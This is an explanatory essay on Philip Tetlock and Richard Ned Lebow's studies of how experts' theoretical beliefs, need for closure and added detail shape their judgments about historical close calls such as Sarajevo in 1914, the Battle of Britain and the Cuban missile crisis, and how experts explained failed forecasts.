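# How theoretical commitments and added detail shape experts' counterfactual judgments

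## What counterfactual judgments are and how they are measured

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. Historians and political scientists use such claims to argue about causes, and governments use them to draw lessons from old crises. Between 1998 and 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, working for part of that time with the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, asked experts on world politics to judge counterfactuals about well-known episodes. The experts' answers followed their theories and also varied with how finely a question divided the possibilities. Both findings matter to anyone who treats a detailed story as evidence about the past or, as with recent scenarios about artificial intelligence, the future.

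### The wrong turn in Sarajevo

One example of a counterfactual judgment is the claim that war would not have broken out in August 1914 if the driver of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, had not taken a wrong turn. In Lebow's (2000) account in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, one assassin had already failed to kill the Archduke on the way to Sarajevo's city hall. Later the procession took a wrong turn, and the Archduke's car stopped so that the cars ahead could back up. It stopped in front of a bar that a second assassin, Gavrilo Princip, had just left. Princip stepped forward and fired twice at point-blank range. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and within six weeks most of the great powers were at war.

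The "if" part of the claim, that the driver keeps to the right road, is its antecedent. The "then" part, that no war comes in August, is its consequent. A connecting principle, which usually goes unstated, links the two. Here it is the assumption that Austria-Hungary would not have moved against Serbia that summer if its heir had not been murdered, and that without that move the other powers would have stayed at peace. The claim is a close-call counterfactual because a very small change would supposedly have led to a very different history.

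Counterfactual questions need careful wording, because two experts who disagree about whether war would have followed had the Archduke survived at Sarajevo may have different questions in mind. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, notes that Austria's response might have depended on how the Archduke survived. Princip could have missed altogether, missed him but killed his wife Sophie, or never fired. "No war" is just as ambiguous. It could mean no Austro-Serbian war or no world war, and it could cover one summer or several years.

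### Why causal claims need counterfactuals

Anyone who says that the Archduke's assassination caused the war is also judging, perhaps without noticing, what would have happened if the attempt had failed. Fearon (1991) gives the statistical reason in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*. The degrees of freedom in a study are the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one. One war and one proposed cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and nobody can infer a cause with negative degrees of freedom. The analyst has to add cases, which can be real, such as other crises with and without an assassination, or imagined, such as the same crisis with the Archduke alive.

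Fearon argues that comparing real cases also requires a counterfactual assumption. To read a correlation as an effect, one must assume that the other causes would not have differed systematically had the variable of interest been different. One kind of causal claim is a partial exception. Levy observes that saying a cause was sufficient for an outcome leaves open what would have happened without it, because something else might have produced the same result.

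The economic historian Robert Fogel built a mathematical model of the nineteenth-century American economy without railroads to find out how much they had contributed to growth. He found that little would have been different, according to a summary quoted in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2024). *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) contrasts Fogel with the historian E. H. Carr, who considered counterfactuals a frivolous parlor game and wanted historians to explain why events had to unfold as they did.

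Fogel's study also shows how a connecting principle can undercut the antecedent it is meant to link to the consequent. Fogel argued in part that Americans without railroads would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. Lebow recounts the philosopher Jon Elster's objection that a country with the technology for automobiles would almost certainly have developed railroads as well.

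Nobody can rerun history to test a counterfactual, so the support for it has to come from elsewhere. Fearon names two sources, general principles and historical facts. In his example, "If that match had been struck, it would have lit" is a fair claim because we know about friction, heat and oxygen, and know that this match was dry. New facts can change such a judgment considerably. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, former Kennedy administration officials maintained that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would never have sent the missiles if Kennedy had been more decisive the year before. Evidence that emerged under Gorbachev suggested to Lebow that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve, and had sent the missiles in secret because he feared the American navy would stop them.

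Even evidence that good bears only on the connecting principle. No one can observe the counterfactual world, so researchers have no known correct answers to score experts against. They can instead check whether an expert's answers are consistent with one another, and whether they change with things that should make no difference.

### Covering laws and small changes

The general principles behind a historical explanation have a name that goes back to a dispute in philosophy. Carl Hempel argued in 1942 that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws together with a statement of the conditions that held at the time:

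laws + initial conditions → the event.

On this account, explanation works the same way in history as in physics. For example, the law might be that states combine against a would-be conqueror, and the conditions would be the facts about Napoleon's France. The coalitions against Napoleon would then follow from the two together. A law used in this way is called a covering law. In *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, William Dray disputed the claims that an explanation is incomplete until someone has specified its law and untenable until someone has verified that law.

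The studies of experts do not depend on who was right. They count as a covering law any general causal claim that an expert uses to explain particular events, whether or not the events strictly follow from it. Such claims are contested, and Lebow holds that international relations has no generally accepted theories. An expert who accepts such a claim has reason to doubt that events nearly turned out differently. For example, if the balance of power made a great war all but certain, a driver's mistake cannot have mattered much.

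Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996, reissued 2020) proposed the minimal-rewrite rule for deciding which counterfactuals are worth answering. The antecedent should require "altering as few 'well-established' historical facts as possible" (quoted in Virmajoki's *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, 2020). The rule excludes a counterfactual in which Napoleon has missiles but easily allows one in which Archduke Franz Ferdinand survives. Levy adds that, before the event, the assassination attempt was more likely to fail than to succeed.

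Virmajoki objects that the rule mixes up two questions, since an event can depend on an earlier one even when it is far-fetched to imagine the earlier one not happening. That seems right about causes, but a close call is a claim about how near history came to a different course, which depends on the size of the change.

### Three ways to resist a close call

An expert who believes that Europe in 1914 was heading for war whatever happened in Sarajevo can dispute the claim about the driver at three points.

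The expert can deny that the antecedent could have been different. In the Archduke's case, the expert would argue that the wrong turn was no fluke. Officials had changed the route after the morning's attack and nobody had told the driver, so he did what any driver would have done. This reply is weak here because a single word to the driver would have prevented the turn. It is much stronger against a counterfactual that requires a different economy or form of government.

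The expert can instead accept that the car might have stayed on the right road but deny the connecting principle. On this view, the Archduke goes home alive and war still comes in August. According to Lebow, most historians think that Austria-Hungary used the murder as a pretext and that Germany encouraged it to act. The German chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg, believed that a continental war was inevitable and that Germany's chances of winning it shrank every year. Governments that thought this way might have found another pretext. But they would have had to find it within about five weeks, and the expert has to explain why they would have hurried.

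In the remaining reply, the expert concedes that the driver's mistake may have brought on the war in August 1914, but says that without it some other Balkan crisis would have done the same in 1915 or 1917. This is a second-order counterfactual, in which history leaves its course and then returns to it. Lebow gives another example from the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker. They think the Spanish Armada could well have landed an army in 1588 and that Spain would then have conquered England. But they also think England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon, under Philip II's less capable successor.

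Experts disagree about 1914. According to Levy, the historian Paul Schroeder argued that the changes needed to avoid the war were too many and too difficult, while Lebow has argued that without the assassination the war would almost certainly not have occurred. The second-order reply is the hardest of the three to refute because it does not commit the expert to a particular crisis or date. It does not refute the literal claim about August 1914, but it makes that claim much less interesting.

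### Closure, hedgehogs and hindsight

Experts with the same theory may still differ in how firmly they hold it. To measure this, the studies borrow from a questionnaire on the need for closure, which the psychologists Donna Webster and Arie Kruglanski published in 1994. It measures how strongly a person prefers firm, simple answers. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as that they dislike questions with many possible answers, or that they usually make important decisions quickly and confidently. Agreeing with some other statements lowers the score, such as that in most conflicts one can see how both sides could be right.

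In later work, above all the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock folds some of these items into a broader scale that runs from hedgehogs to foxes. The labels come from Isaiah Berlin's essay on a line by the Greek poet Archilochus, which says that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. A hedgehog explains the outbreak of war in 1914 with one big idea, such as the balance of power, and explains most other wars the same way. A fox draws on many smaller ideas and might mention railway timetables, the Kaiser's temper and bad luck. Most people fall somewhere between the two.

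Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. It affects hedgehogs and foxes alike. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with accounts of obscure episodes, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who learned how an episode had ended gave that ending a higher probability than readers who did not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they had not been told. Lebow writes that knowing the outcome makes it hard to recall that we were once unsure. Experts had thought a peaceful end to the Cold War improbable, but afterwards many called it almost inevitable. Tetlock describes Carr's way of doing history as "almost a prescription for hindsight bias", because Carr starts from what happened and looks only for reasons why it had to happen.

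### Two rules that any set of probabilities must obey

With no answer key, the studies lean on two rules of probability. They hold whatever the truth about 1914 may be.

An outcome and its complement, meaning everything else that could have happened, must sum to 1:

P(war) + P(no war) = 1.

An expert who gives war a 70 percent chance has thereby given peace 30 percent.

The other rule, extensionality, is that two descriptions of the same set of events must get the same probability. "A great-power war begins by 1920" covers the same events as "a great-power war begins by 1920, either in the Balkans or somewhere else", so an expert who gives the longer description a higher number has made a mistake, whatever the right number is. If the expert judges the two kinds of war separately, and the kinds do not overlap, the two answers must add up to the probability of a great-power war beginning by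 1920. Dividing a class of outcomes into separate kinds like this is called unpacking. Support theory, discussed later, is a psychological account of why people break the rule.

Elaboration, which adds steps to one particular story, is a different operation and falls outside the rule. "War begins in the Balkans in 1916 after a second assassination" covers fewer possible events than "war begins in the Balkans", so its probability should be no higher. Adding several steps can lower the probability sharply. Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to sixty-five and founds a style that holds romanticism and nationalism in check, which spares Europe both world wars. If that story has five steps, and each has an even chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of about 0.03.

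### Drawing the two curves

Researchers can use the complement rule to test an expert's view of a whole crisis. The expert first names the date by which the actual outcome had become inevitable, when its probability was 1. The expert then works back through earlier dates and judges how likely the outcome was at each one. Plotted against time, these judgments form the inevitability curve, which normally rises towards 1.

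For the impossibility curve, the expert instead names the date by which every alternative had become impossible, assigns the alternatives a probability of 0 at that date, and works backward. Despite its name, the curve shows how likely the alternatives still were, so it normally falls over time. In the study of the missile crisis that Lebow describes, experts answered one question about when some form of peaceful resolution became inevitable and another about when all the more violent alternatives became impossible.

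The two questions are complementary, so for every date *t*

inevitability(*t*) + impossibility(*t*) = 1,

and each curve should be the other's mirror image about the line at 0.5. Here are the answers of an imaginary expert on the outbreak of a great-power war in August 1914.

| Date in 1914 | Likelihood of the war | Likelihood of all alternatives, if coherent | Likelihood the expert gives the alternatives | Sum of the expert's two answers |
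|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June, assassination | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 23 July, ultimatum to Serbia | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| 28 July, Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| 30 July, Russia orders general mobilisation | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 1 August, Germany declares war on Russia | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The table doesn't show how likely war was on 23 July. The expert may be right that the probability of war was 0.45, or that the probability of the alternatives was 0.70, but not both. One such table also wouldn't prove much, because people get tired and answer carelessly. But careless answers should give sums below 1 about as often as above it. If many experts' sums consistently fall on the same side of 1, carelessness is a poor explanation. It is more likely that asking about the alternatives elicits a different judgment from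 asking about what happened.

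## Theoretical beliefs and the rejection of close calls in history

Two experts can disagree about how close Germany came to winning the Second World War even when both give coherent answers, so the rules of probability can't settle the disagreement. But experts' theories predicted such disagreements fairly well in a survey that Tetlock published in 1998 and in three further studies with Lebow in 2001. Experts who accepted a covering law tended to reject the close calls that threatened it, and this tendency was usually stronger in those with a high need for closure.

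In his chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), Tetlock distinguishes two ways of reaching such judgments. Reasoning is theory-driven if an expert's abstract beliefs predict their answers, and data-driven if the specific facts of each episode constrain those answers. Everyone reasons in both ways to some extent. A historian who knows every detail of the Battle of Britain still needs some general idea of what air power can achieve, and even the most committed theorist needs basic facts, such as who was fighting. The studies give a rough idea of how much theory contributed to the experts' answers, but it is harder to determine how much it should have contributed.

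### The survey of 1998

In the first study of *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock surveyed 94 professional observers of world politics, 37 percent of the roughly 250 he approached. The experts rated how much they agreed with general theories of world politics and answered a questionnaire on their need for closure and simplicity. They also judged close calls that conflicted with some of the theories.

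One of the theories was neorealist balancing, the covering law that states combine against a would-be conqueror and so preserve the balance of power. Someone who accepts this would see Hitler's defeat as close to certain once his ambitions were clear. Tetlock's close calls put that in doubt. In one, Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, keeps bombing British airbases and radar stations in 1940, and Germany wins the Battle of Britain. In another, the German military makes better use of local people's resentment of Stalin's regime, and the Soviet Union collapses. Both changes are small compared with their supposed effects. If Germany could have beaten Britain by choosing different targets, then Europe escaped conquest partly by luck, and the balance of power explains less than believers in the theory think.

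The experts used nine-point scales to rate how easily the antecedent of each close call could have been true, how likely the consequent would then have been, and how much world history would have changed in the long run. An expert could resist a close call by giving a low rating on any of these scales, which correspond to the three replies about the driver in Sarajevo.

Experts can respond in three ways to the claim that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring's bombers had not switched to London in September 1940. An expert who denies the antecedent can argue that the switch was not a whim, because Hitler wanted revenge for British raids on Berlin. An expert who denies the connecting principle can argue that the Royal Air Force would have pulled its squadrons back beyond the range of German fighters and kept them for the invasion. Finally, an expert can grant that Germany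 would have won the battle but argue that the Soviet Union and the United States would have crushed it a few years later anyway. This last response is a second-order counterfactual, and one would expect it from the theory of balancing.

Experts committed to a theory gave all three replies more often than other experts did. They used the second-order reply most and denied the antecedent least. This order is unsurprising, since the second-order reply is the hardest of the three to refute. Denying the antecedent means arguing that Göring could not have given a different order, which is awkward for anyone who knows how often commanders changed their minds.

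### The three studies of 2001

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked experts similar questions about three covering laws. One group of 87 experts, 29 percent of those invited, answered questions about balancing and nuclear deterrence. Another group of 63, 31 percent of those invited, answered questions about the rise of the West.

Believers in deterrence held that fear of nuclear retaliation kept the United States and the Soviet Union from war, so they should think the Cold War was safer than it looked. In one close call that challenges this belief, bad weather delays the discovery of the Soviet missiles in Cuba until they are ready to fire, and the Soviet Union then refuses to withdraw them. In another, Stalin survives his 1953 stroke in a reckless state of mind, and a third world war breaks out within a few years. Another belief was that European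 societies had advantages, for example in their institutions and culture, that made their eventual dominance very likely. The close calls that challenge it included one in which the Mongols press on into western Europe and another in which China has emperors more sympathetic to trade and technology.

Tetlock and Lebow used regression, a method for estimating how an outcome varies with several measures at once. Here the outcome was how strongly an expert rejected the close calls that threatened a given belief. The equation had roughly this form:

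rejection = *a* + *b*₁ × belief + *b*₂ × closure + *b*₃ × (belief × closure)

The coefficient *b*₁ is for the strength of the expert's belief, *b*₂ for need for closure, and *b*₃ for the two multiplied together.

| Covering law | Number of experts | Coefficient for belief | Coefficient for belief × closure | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 87 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Nuclear deterrence | 87 (the same group) | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
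| Rise of the West | 63 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The positive coefficients for belief mean that experts with stronger theoretical beliefs rejected close calls more. The product term represents an interaction, in which the effect of one measure depends on the level of another. Here, belief in balancing was associated with a larger increase in rejection among experts with a high need for closure.

A calculation makes the size of this clearer. Suppose that closure scores count up and down from the average expert's score. The slope for belief, which is the extra rejection that goes with one more unit of belief, is then

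*b*₁ + *b*₃ × closure.

For balancing, the slope is 0.96 for an expert of average closure, 0.96 + 0.74 = 1.70 for someone one unit above the average, and 0.96 − 0.74 = 0.22 for someone one unit below it. So two experts may believe equally firmly in balancing, yet only one may find it hard to imagine Germany winning the Battle of Britain. How the scales are built affects the exact figures but not the pattern, which is that the theory made much less difference among experts who are relaxed about open questions.

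An R-squared of 0.47 means that the two questionnaire scores together account for nearly half of the variation in how strongly these experts rejected close calls. That is a large share for a study of opinions, though some of it may come from the method, since the same people rated everything on similar scales. R-squared does not measure how much weight a given expert puts on theory. If all 87 experts had believed in balancing equally firmly, that belief could not have explained any difference between them, and R-squared would have been lower even if they had all reasoned from theory alone.

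The evidence that need for closure matters is weaker than the evidence that belief does. In the 1998 survey, the two did not interact for close calls that undid the Cold War or the outcome of World War II. Believers with a low need for closure resisted these close calls about as much as other believers did. The World War II result is the bigger problem, because that war's outcome is the standard case for balancing, and balancing gave the largest interaction in 2001. Chance may explain some of this, since interactions are much harder to detect than simple correlations and 94 people is a small sample. But chance could also have contributed to the interactions that did appear. Within these samples, the link between belief and rejection seems well supported, and the extra effect of need for closure seems likely but not settled.

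### Cloud over Cuba

Experts' beliefs were less closely related to their judgments of the antecedent than to their other two ratings. On average, the strength of an expert's belief correlated at about 0.54 with rejecting the connecting principle and with rejecting the long-term effects, but at only 0.29 with judging that the antecedent could not easily have been different. Belief thus accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in the first two judgments and about 8 percent in the third.

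This contrast is more informative than the overall correlation because the theories bear on only some of the ratings. Someone who believes in deterrence has a reason to think that Khrushchev would have backed down even with working missiles in Cuba, which is a judgment about the connecting principle. The same person has a reason to think that a worse crisis would still have ended without war, which is a judgment about long-term effects. But the theory of deterrence has no bearing on whether the weather over Cuba could have been cloudier in October 1962, so believers and skeptics should not differ systematically on that question.

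It is easy to imagine different weather. Bad weather had already delayed the decisive American reconnaissance flight by several days before an aircraft photographed the missile sites on 14 October. An expert who doubts that it could have delayed the flight longer needs a meteorological reason, which a theory of deterrence doesn't provide.

Even a correlation of 0.29 for the antecedents is troubling, because in a perfectly logical group of experts it should be near 0. Such a group could still produce a correlation of 0.54 with the other two ratings. Some antecedents are hard to believe for good reasons. For example, Nazi racial policy made it difficult for the German military to court the peoples it had conquered. But this should lower everyone's ratings, and by no more for people who believe in balancing than for people who don't.

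A less damning explanation is that experts may not have kept the three questions apart. Someone who thinks the whole story about Cuba is silly may mark it down on every scale, including the one about the weather. That would still be a mistake, but only in filling in the form, and the same expert might answer sensibly if asked about the weather alone. Another possibility is that some experts think history had little room to go differently. They would therefore find covering laws attractive and also think most antecedents were hard to change, whether or not those antecedents threatened their theories. One could test this by checking whether believers in balancing also resist close calls unrelated to balancing, using the 87 experts who answered about both balancing and deterrence.

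The size of the gap between 0.29 and 0.54 is also uncertain. In a sample of 87, a correlation of 0.29 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.08 to 0.47. The antecedents were also small changes that most people could easily imagine, so their ratings may not have varied much, and measures that vary little tend to correlate weakly with other measures. The true influence of theory on judgments about antecedents could therefore be much weaker or stronger than 0.29 suggests.

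### When a theory should decide

Tetlock raises the main objection to calling any of this a bias, which is that anyone who holds a theory should reject what contradicts it. An engineer who believes in the conservation of energy is right to dismiss a design for a perpetual motion machine without looking for the faulty part. A political scientist who believes in balancing might defend dismissing a German victory on the same grounds.

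The objection is easy to put in terms of probability. Let *T* be the claim that balancing is a reliable law, and *C* the claim that Germany would have won the war if Göring had stuck to the airbases. Suppose that everyone agrees on two things. If balancing is reliable, *C* has a probability of 0.05, and if it is not, *C* has a probability of 0.40. An expert's overall probability for the close call is then

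P(*C*) = 0.05 × P(*T*) + 0.40 × (1 − P(*T*)).

An expert who is 90 percent sure of balancing should give the close call a probability of 0.085, and one who is 20 percent sure should give it 0.33. Neither has made an error, yet among many such experts, belief in the theory would correlate strongly with rejection of the close call. A correlation of 0.54 with the connecting principle is therefore not evidence of bias on its own. It would be stranger if experts' theories made no difference to these answers, since theories are supposed to inform such judgments.

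Whether the inference is sound depends on where the expert's confidence in the theory comes from. A scholar might study the coalitions against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Kaiser Wilhelm II, find that would-be conquerors of Europe usually lose for the same reason, and conclude that Hitler's Germany had poor chances whatever Göring did. This reasoning is sound because the evidence for the theory comes from cases other than the one being judged. The conclusion may still be wrong, since three earlier coalitions are not many and Hitler's Germany differed from Napoleon's France.

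An expert reasons in a circle by using Hitler's defeat as evidence for a theory and then using the theory to conclude that the defeat was assured. Suppose the expert starts with even odds that balancing is reliable, and that the probability of a German defeat is 0.95 if it is and 0.60 if it is not. Germany's defeat should then raise the expert's confidence in balancing from 0.50 to about 0.61. But suppose the expert then reasons that Germany was bound to lose because balancing is probably true, and treats this "inevitable" defeat as further evidence for the theory. Updating a second time would raise confidence to about 0.71, but only because the expert has counted the same defeat twice.

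The example also shows why a fair test of a covering law requires considering close calls. How much Germany's defeat supports balancing depends on how likely Germany was to lose if balancing is not a reliable law (0.60 in the calculation). If Germany would have lost anyway because it lacked oil, the defeat is hardly any evidence for balancing. An expert who refuses to consider how the war might have gone differently cannot estimate this probability.

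In practice it is hard to tell the two kinds of reasoning apart. Most covering laws in international relations rest on a few famous wars, and people ask counterfactual questions about those same wars. An expert may learn about balancing from a textbook whose main example is Hitler, then years later use balancing to dismiss a close call about Hitler without remembering where the belief came from.

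The engineer also has a better-tested theory than the political scientist. The conservation of energy has survived a vast number of tests, many of them designed to break it, whereas Lebow does not think that international relations has any generally accepted theories. Few political scientists can justify a P(*T*) anywhere near 1 in the formula above. Some of them may also be wrong about what their theories imply. Balancing theory predicts that a coalition will form, but a coalition can form and still lose. A believer in the theory who gives *C* a probability of 0.05 must think that such coalitions usually succeed as well as usually form.

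In *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that one can also be confident about a counterfactual by extrapolating from how often similar events happen and looking only a few years ahead. If Julius Caesar had not been assassinated in 44 BC, Caplan argues, he would very probably have led Rome for another five or ten years, and the civil war that followed his death would not have occurred. Caplan thinks we can only guess whether the empire would then have lasted longer. Likewise, he argues that incidents shocking enough to spark a major war are rare, so without the assassination at Sarajevo, Europe would very likely have had at least a few more years of peace.

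Caplan's advice is sensible, but applying it still depends on theory. Citing the rarity of shocking incidents treats the war as the product of one. Someone who blames the alliances and the arms race would want to know how long such tense arrangements usually last, and might expect the war to come sooner. People with these different theories of what caused the war would count different sets of past cases. The Caesar example works better because hardly anyone has a theory that the civil war after his murder would have broken out without it.

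Caplan also argues that Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* shows experts to be overconfident on subjects that are controversial among experts, because Tetlock deliberately left out questions that respondents would have found too easy. Something similar probably holds for the close calls. Experts disagree about whether Germany could have beaten the Soviet Union because the facts do not settle it, so their theories can influence their answers more. If Tetlock had asked whether Caesar would have lived past March 44 BC without the conspiracy, theories of world politics would presumably have made no difference to the answers. The correlation of 0.54 describes disputed questions, so it does not show how strongly theory influences historical judgment in general.

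### Can need for closure decide between logic and bias?

The interaction offers some further evidence against the purely logical explanation. What a belief implies does not depend on the temperament of the person who holds it. If balancing makes a German victory unlikely, then relaxed and impatient experts who believe in balancing with equal confidence, and who agree about everything else, should reject the close call equally firmly. In the 2001 studies they did not, so logic alone can't explain the judgments of both groups.

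Tetlock cautions that the data do not show whether experts with a high need for closure were nearer the truth than the others. Perhaps they drew the right conclusions from their theories while the others failed to notice what their own beliefs implied. He ends the 1998 paper by noting that an admirer would call a willingness to entertain close calls open-mindedness, while a critic would say that such people can be talked into anything. Later experiments gave the critic some support, since the experts who were most open to alternative histories were also the most likely to give them too much probability in total.

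Measurement noise could also explain why the slope for belief is steeper among people with a high need for closure, without any error in their reasoning. Questionnaires measure beliefs imperfectly, and noise in a measure makes its relation to other things look weaker than it is. People with a high need for closure may have more settled opinions and report them more consistently. Their belief scores would then contain less noise, which would make the slope steeper even if both groups reasoned in the same way. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the beliefs twice and compare how stable the answers were in each group.

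The interaction is suggestive, but the 0.29 correlation with the antecedents is better evidence of bias because it does not depend on any assumption about which temperament leads to better judgment. We need only assume that a theory of deterrence should not change anyone's opinion of the weather.

### Direction, politics and the people who did not reply

All these results are correlations, so they fit several causal explanations. Tetlock and Lebow's title suggests that experts already hold a covering law and reject close calls to protect it. But an expert might equally begin by judging particular close calls and form the theory from them. A military historian who concludes, after years of studying the Battle of Britain, that Germany could not have won it has gained a reason to believe in something like balancing. A general feeling that history could rarely have gone differently might also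 produce both the theory and the rejections.

A single survey can't separate these possibilities. Researchers have to change something and see whether the answers change. Tetlock and Lebow did this in experiments on the Cuban missile crisis, where the correlations between experts' theoretical beliefs and their rejection of close calls fell after the experts had unpacked the alternatives. They write that counterfactual reasoning is "not totally theory-driven" and that many experts can surprise themselves when encouraged to imagine the implications of a particular change.

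The beliefs in the studies described here were mostly theories of world politics, which people of any party can hold. For example, voters on the left and the right can both think that states balance against a rising power. The summary of Tetlock's 2002 chapter connects counterfactual beliefs to an expert's "general ideological outlook", a phrase that readers could mistake for partisanship. The belief about the rise of the West is closer to ordinary politics, because people outside universities also argue about whether the West owed its success to its own institutions. But its coefficient was the smallest of the three, so there is no sign here that more political beliefs had a stronger effect.

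Between 63 and 71 percent of those invited did not take part, which matters, though less than it might seem to. Historians who share Carr's view of counterfactuals as a parlor game probably threw the questionnaire away. If so, the samples contained too many people who enjoy such questions, and the average expert may be more hostile to close calls than the results imply. The effect on the correlations is harder to guess. Leaving out the most hostile experts would narrow the range of opinion, which usually weakens correlations. But people with strong theories about the causes of wars may have been especially keen to reply, which would have strengthened them.

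### One pair of averages in two papers

The 1998 and 2001 papers report the same average correlations, 0.54 for the connecting principles and long-term effects and 0.29 for the antecedents. This is odd if the samples were separate, because sampling error would usually make the estimates differ by several hundredths even if the true correlations were identical. By a rough calculation, two independent samples of about 90 people would match to two decimal places on one such correlation 3 or 4 percent of the time, and on both about once in a thousand. Averages over many close calls vary less than single correlations, so they are more likely to match, but a match would still be surprising.

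The two papers' samples differed in size (94 in one paper, 87 and 63 in the other) and response rate, and no respondent in 1998 is known to have answered questions about the rise of the West. But the samples may have overlapped, since both papers drew on the same fairly small profession within a few years of each other and used questions about balancing. The later paper might also have repeated averages from the earlier one. Whatever the reason, it would be unwise to treat the two papers as independent confirmations of the contrast between 0.54 and 0.29. The 2001 regressions are stronger evidence because they have their own coefficients.

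Independent replications would settle the matter, but neither the 1998 survey nor the three studies of 2001 has a well-known replication. The same researcher designed the measures, chose the close calls and analysed the answers in all four. That is normal for a new line of research, but the studies are now more than twenty years old. A new team could repeat them cheaply, preferably with close calls chosen by people who did not know which theories the events were supposed to count against.

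A replication would show whether the pattern holds, but not whose judgments were right. To get some evidence on that, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, including Tetlock, propose in *Predicting the Past* (2025) that historians make explicit predictions, or "retrodictions", about what happened in the past where evidence is missing, and score them when archives open. In a retrodiction tournament, the organisers would collect recently released documents, describe the background to participants, and ask them to predict what the documents show and state how confident they are.

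Historians already make such predictions without calling them that. Gill and colleagues give the example of Britain's large debts to the United States after World War I. At least one historian concluded that the issue was effectively settled in 1940, when Churchill and Roosevelt formed a close relationship. The historian had no direct evidence for this, but it was a plausible inference from a general idea of how allies behave. British and American archives have since shown that the debts kept causing diplomatic tension for decades, and Britain still has not paid them.

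Gill and colleagues distinguish retrodictions, which are about the factual past, from counterfactuals, which are about a history that never took place. Judgments about close calls are counterfactual, and no archive can show what would have happened if the weather over Cuba had been worse. But both kinds of judgment draw on the same beliefs about how states and leaders behave. If believers in deterrence were unusually good at guessing what Soviet documents show about Khrushchev's intentions, there would be a reason to trust their claim that he would have backed down. The evidence for their theory would also come from outside the disputed case, which is the condition that keeps theory-guided judgment from becoming circular.

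No such scores exist yet. Gill and colleagues write that hedgehogs did no better than random guessing at forecasting the future, while foxes showed modest foresight. They consider it unclear which group predicts the past better. A grand theory can fill gaps in the record consistently, which is an advantage if the theory is right. They mention Eric Hobsbawm, who thought Marxism helped him understand history and whose critics thought it clouded his judgment. They suggest searching his work for claims that went beyond the evidence he had and checking them against what has come to light since.

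## How experts treated failed forecasts and unwelcome archive finds

Experts can use a close call to defend a failed forecast, even though close calls threaten explanations of what did happen. Suppose a specialist predicted in 1988 that the Communist Party would still rule the Soviet Union in 1993. The party lost power in 1991, but if it very nearly kept it, the specialist can claim to have understood Soviet politics and been unlucky. In the second study of his 1998 paper, Tetlock asked whether experts whose forecasts had failed were readier to accept close calls. In 1999 he reported experiments that varied the evidence experts had to judge.

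### Forecasts for the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada

Tetlock asked specialists on three countries what they expected to happen over the next five years and how confident they were. The main issues were whether the Communist Party would stay in power in the Soviet Union, whether white-minority rule would survive in South Africa, and whether Quebec would leave Canada. Five years later, he asked the same specialists to rate several statements about what had happened, including one that the predicted outcome had almost come about.

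That statement makes no literal sense for someone whose forecast came true. The ratings of accurate forecasters are best read as agreement that the other outcome, which their colleagues had wrongly predicted, almost happened. These were the averages on a nine-point scale:

| Country | Inaccurate forecasters | Accurate forecasters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 7.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
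| South Africa | 7.1 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Canada | 7.6 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the Soviet case, the argument was mostly about August 1991, when hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days. Specialists who had expected the party to stay in power were especially likely to say that the coup had almost succeeded, and that it would have if the plotters had been more resolute and less drunk, or if army officers had obeyed orders to fire on civilians. On South Africa, someone who had expected white rule to last could point to President P. W. Botha's stroke in January 1989. His successor, F. W. de Klerk, released Nelson Mandela a year later.

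Canada was the exception because the close call was on the public record. In October 1995 Quebec voted on sovereignty, and the "no" side won by 50.6 percent to 49.4. If about 27,000 of the more than 4.6 million people who cast valid votes had switched sides, "yes" would have won. Seeing this took no theory of Canadian politics, and forecasters who had expected Canada to hold together agreed that it almost hadn't. But the vote count shows only how close Quebec came to voting "yes". A "yes" vote would have led to an offer of partnership with Canada and then to a dispute over the terms, so some theory is still needed to judge whether Quebec would have become independent.

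Consistent reasoning could explain the large gaps for the other two countries, even though they look like excuses. A specialist who thought in 1988 that Soviet hardliners were strong had a reason to predict that the party would survive, and the same reason to think in 1991 that the coup nearly succeeded. Someone who thought the hardliners were weak would have predicted the opposite and seen the coup as a farce. Both would be applying their theories consistently, and their ratings would still differ by two or three points.

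To tell whether the specialists were making excuses or applying views they already held, researchers would have to ask for those views before the outcome was known. In 1988, they could have asked how likely it was that the party's fate would depend on something small, such as one leader's health or one general's obedience. If the specialists whose forecasts failed later raised their estimates, and those whose forecasts were right lowered theirs, this would show that the success or failure of a forecast affected their view of history. Without those earlier estimates, the ratings show that the two groups disagreed about the coup but only suggest why.

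Accurate forecasters may also have judged in their own favor. If the coup really came close to succeeding, those who had predicted the party's fall were partly lucky, but their average of 4.1 suggests that they mostly didn't think so.

### Other ways to explain a miss

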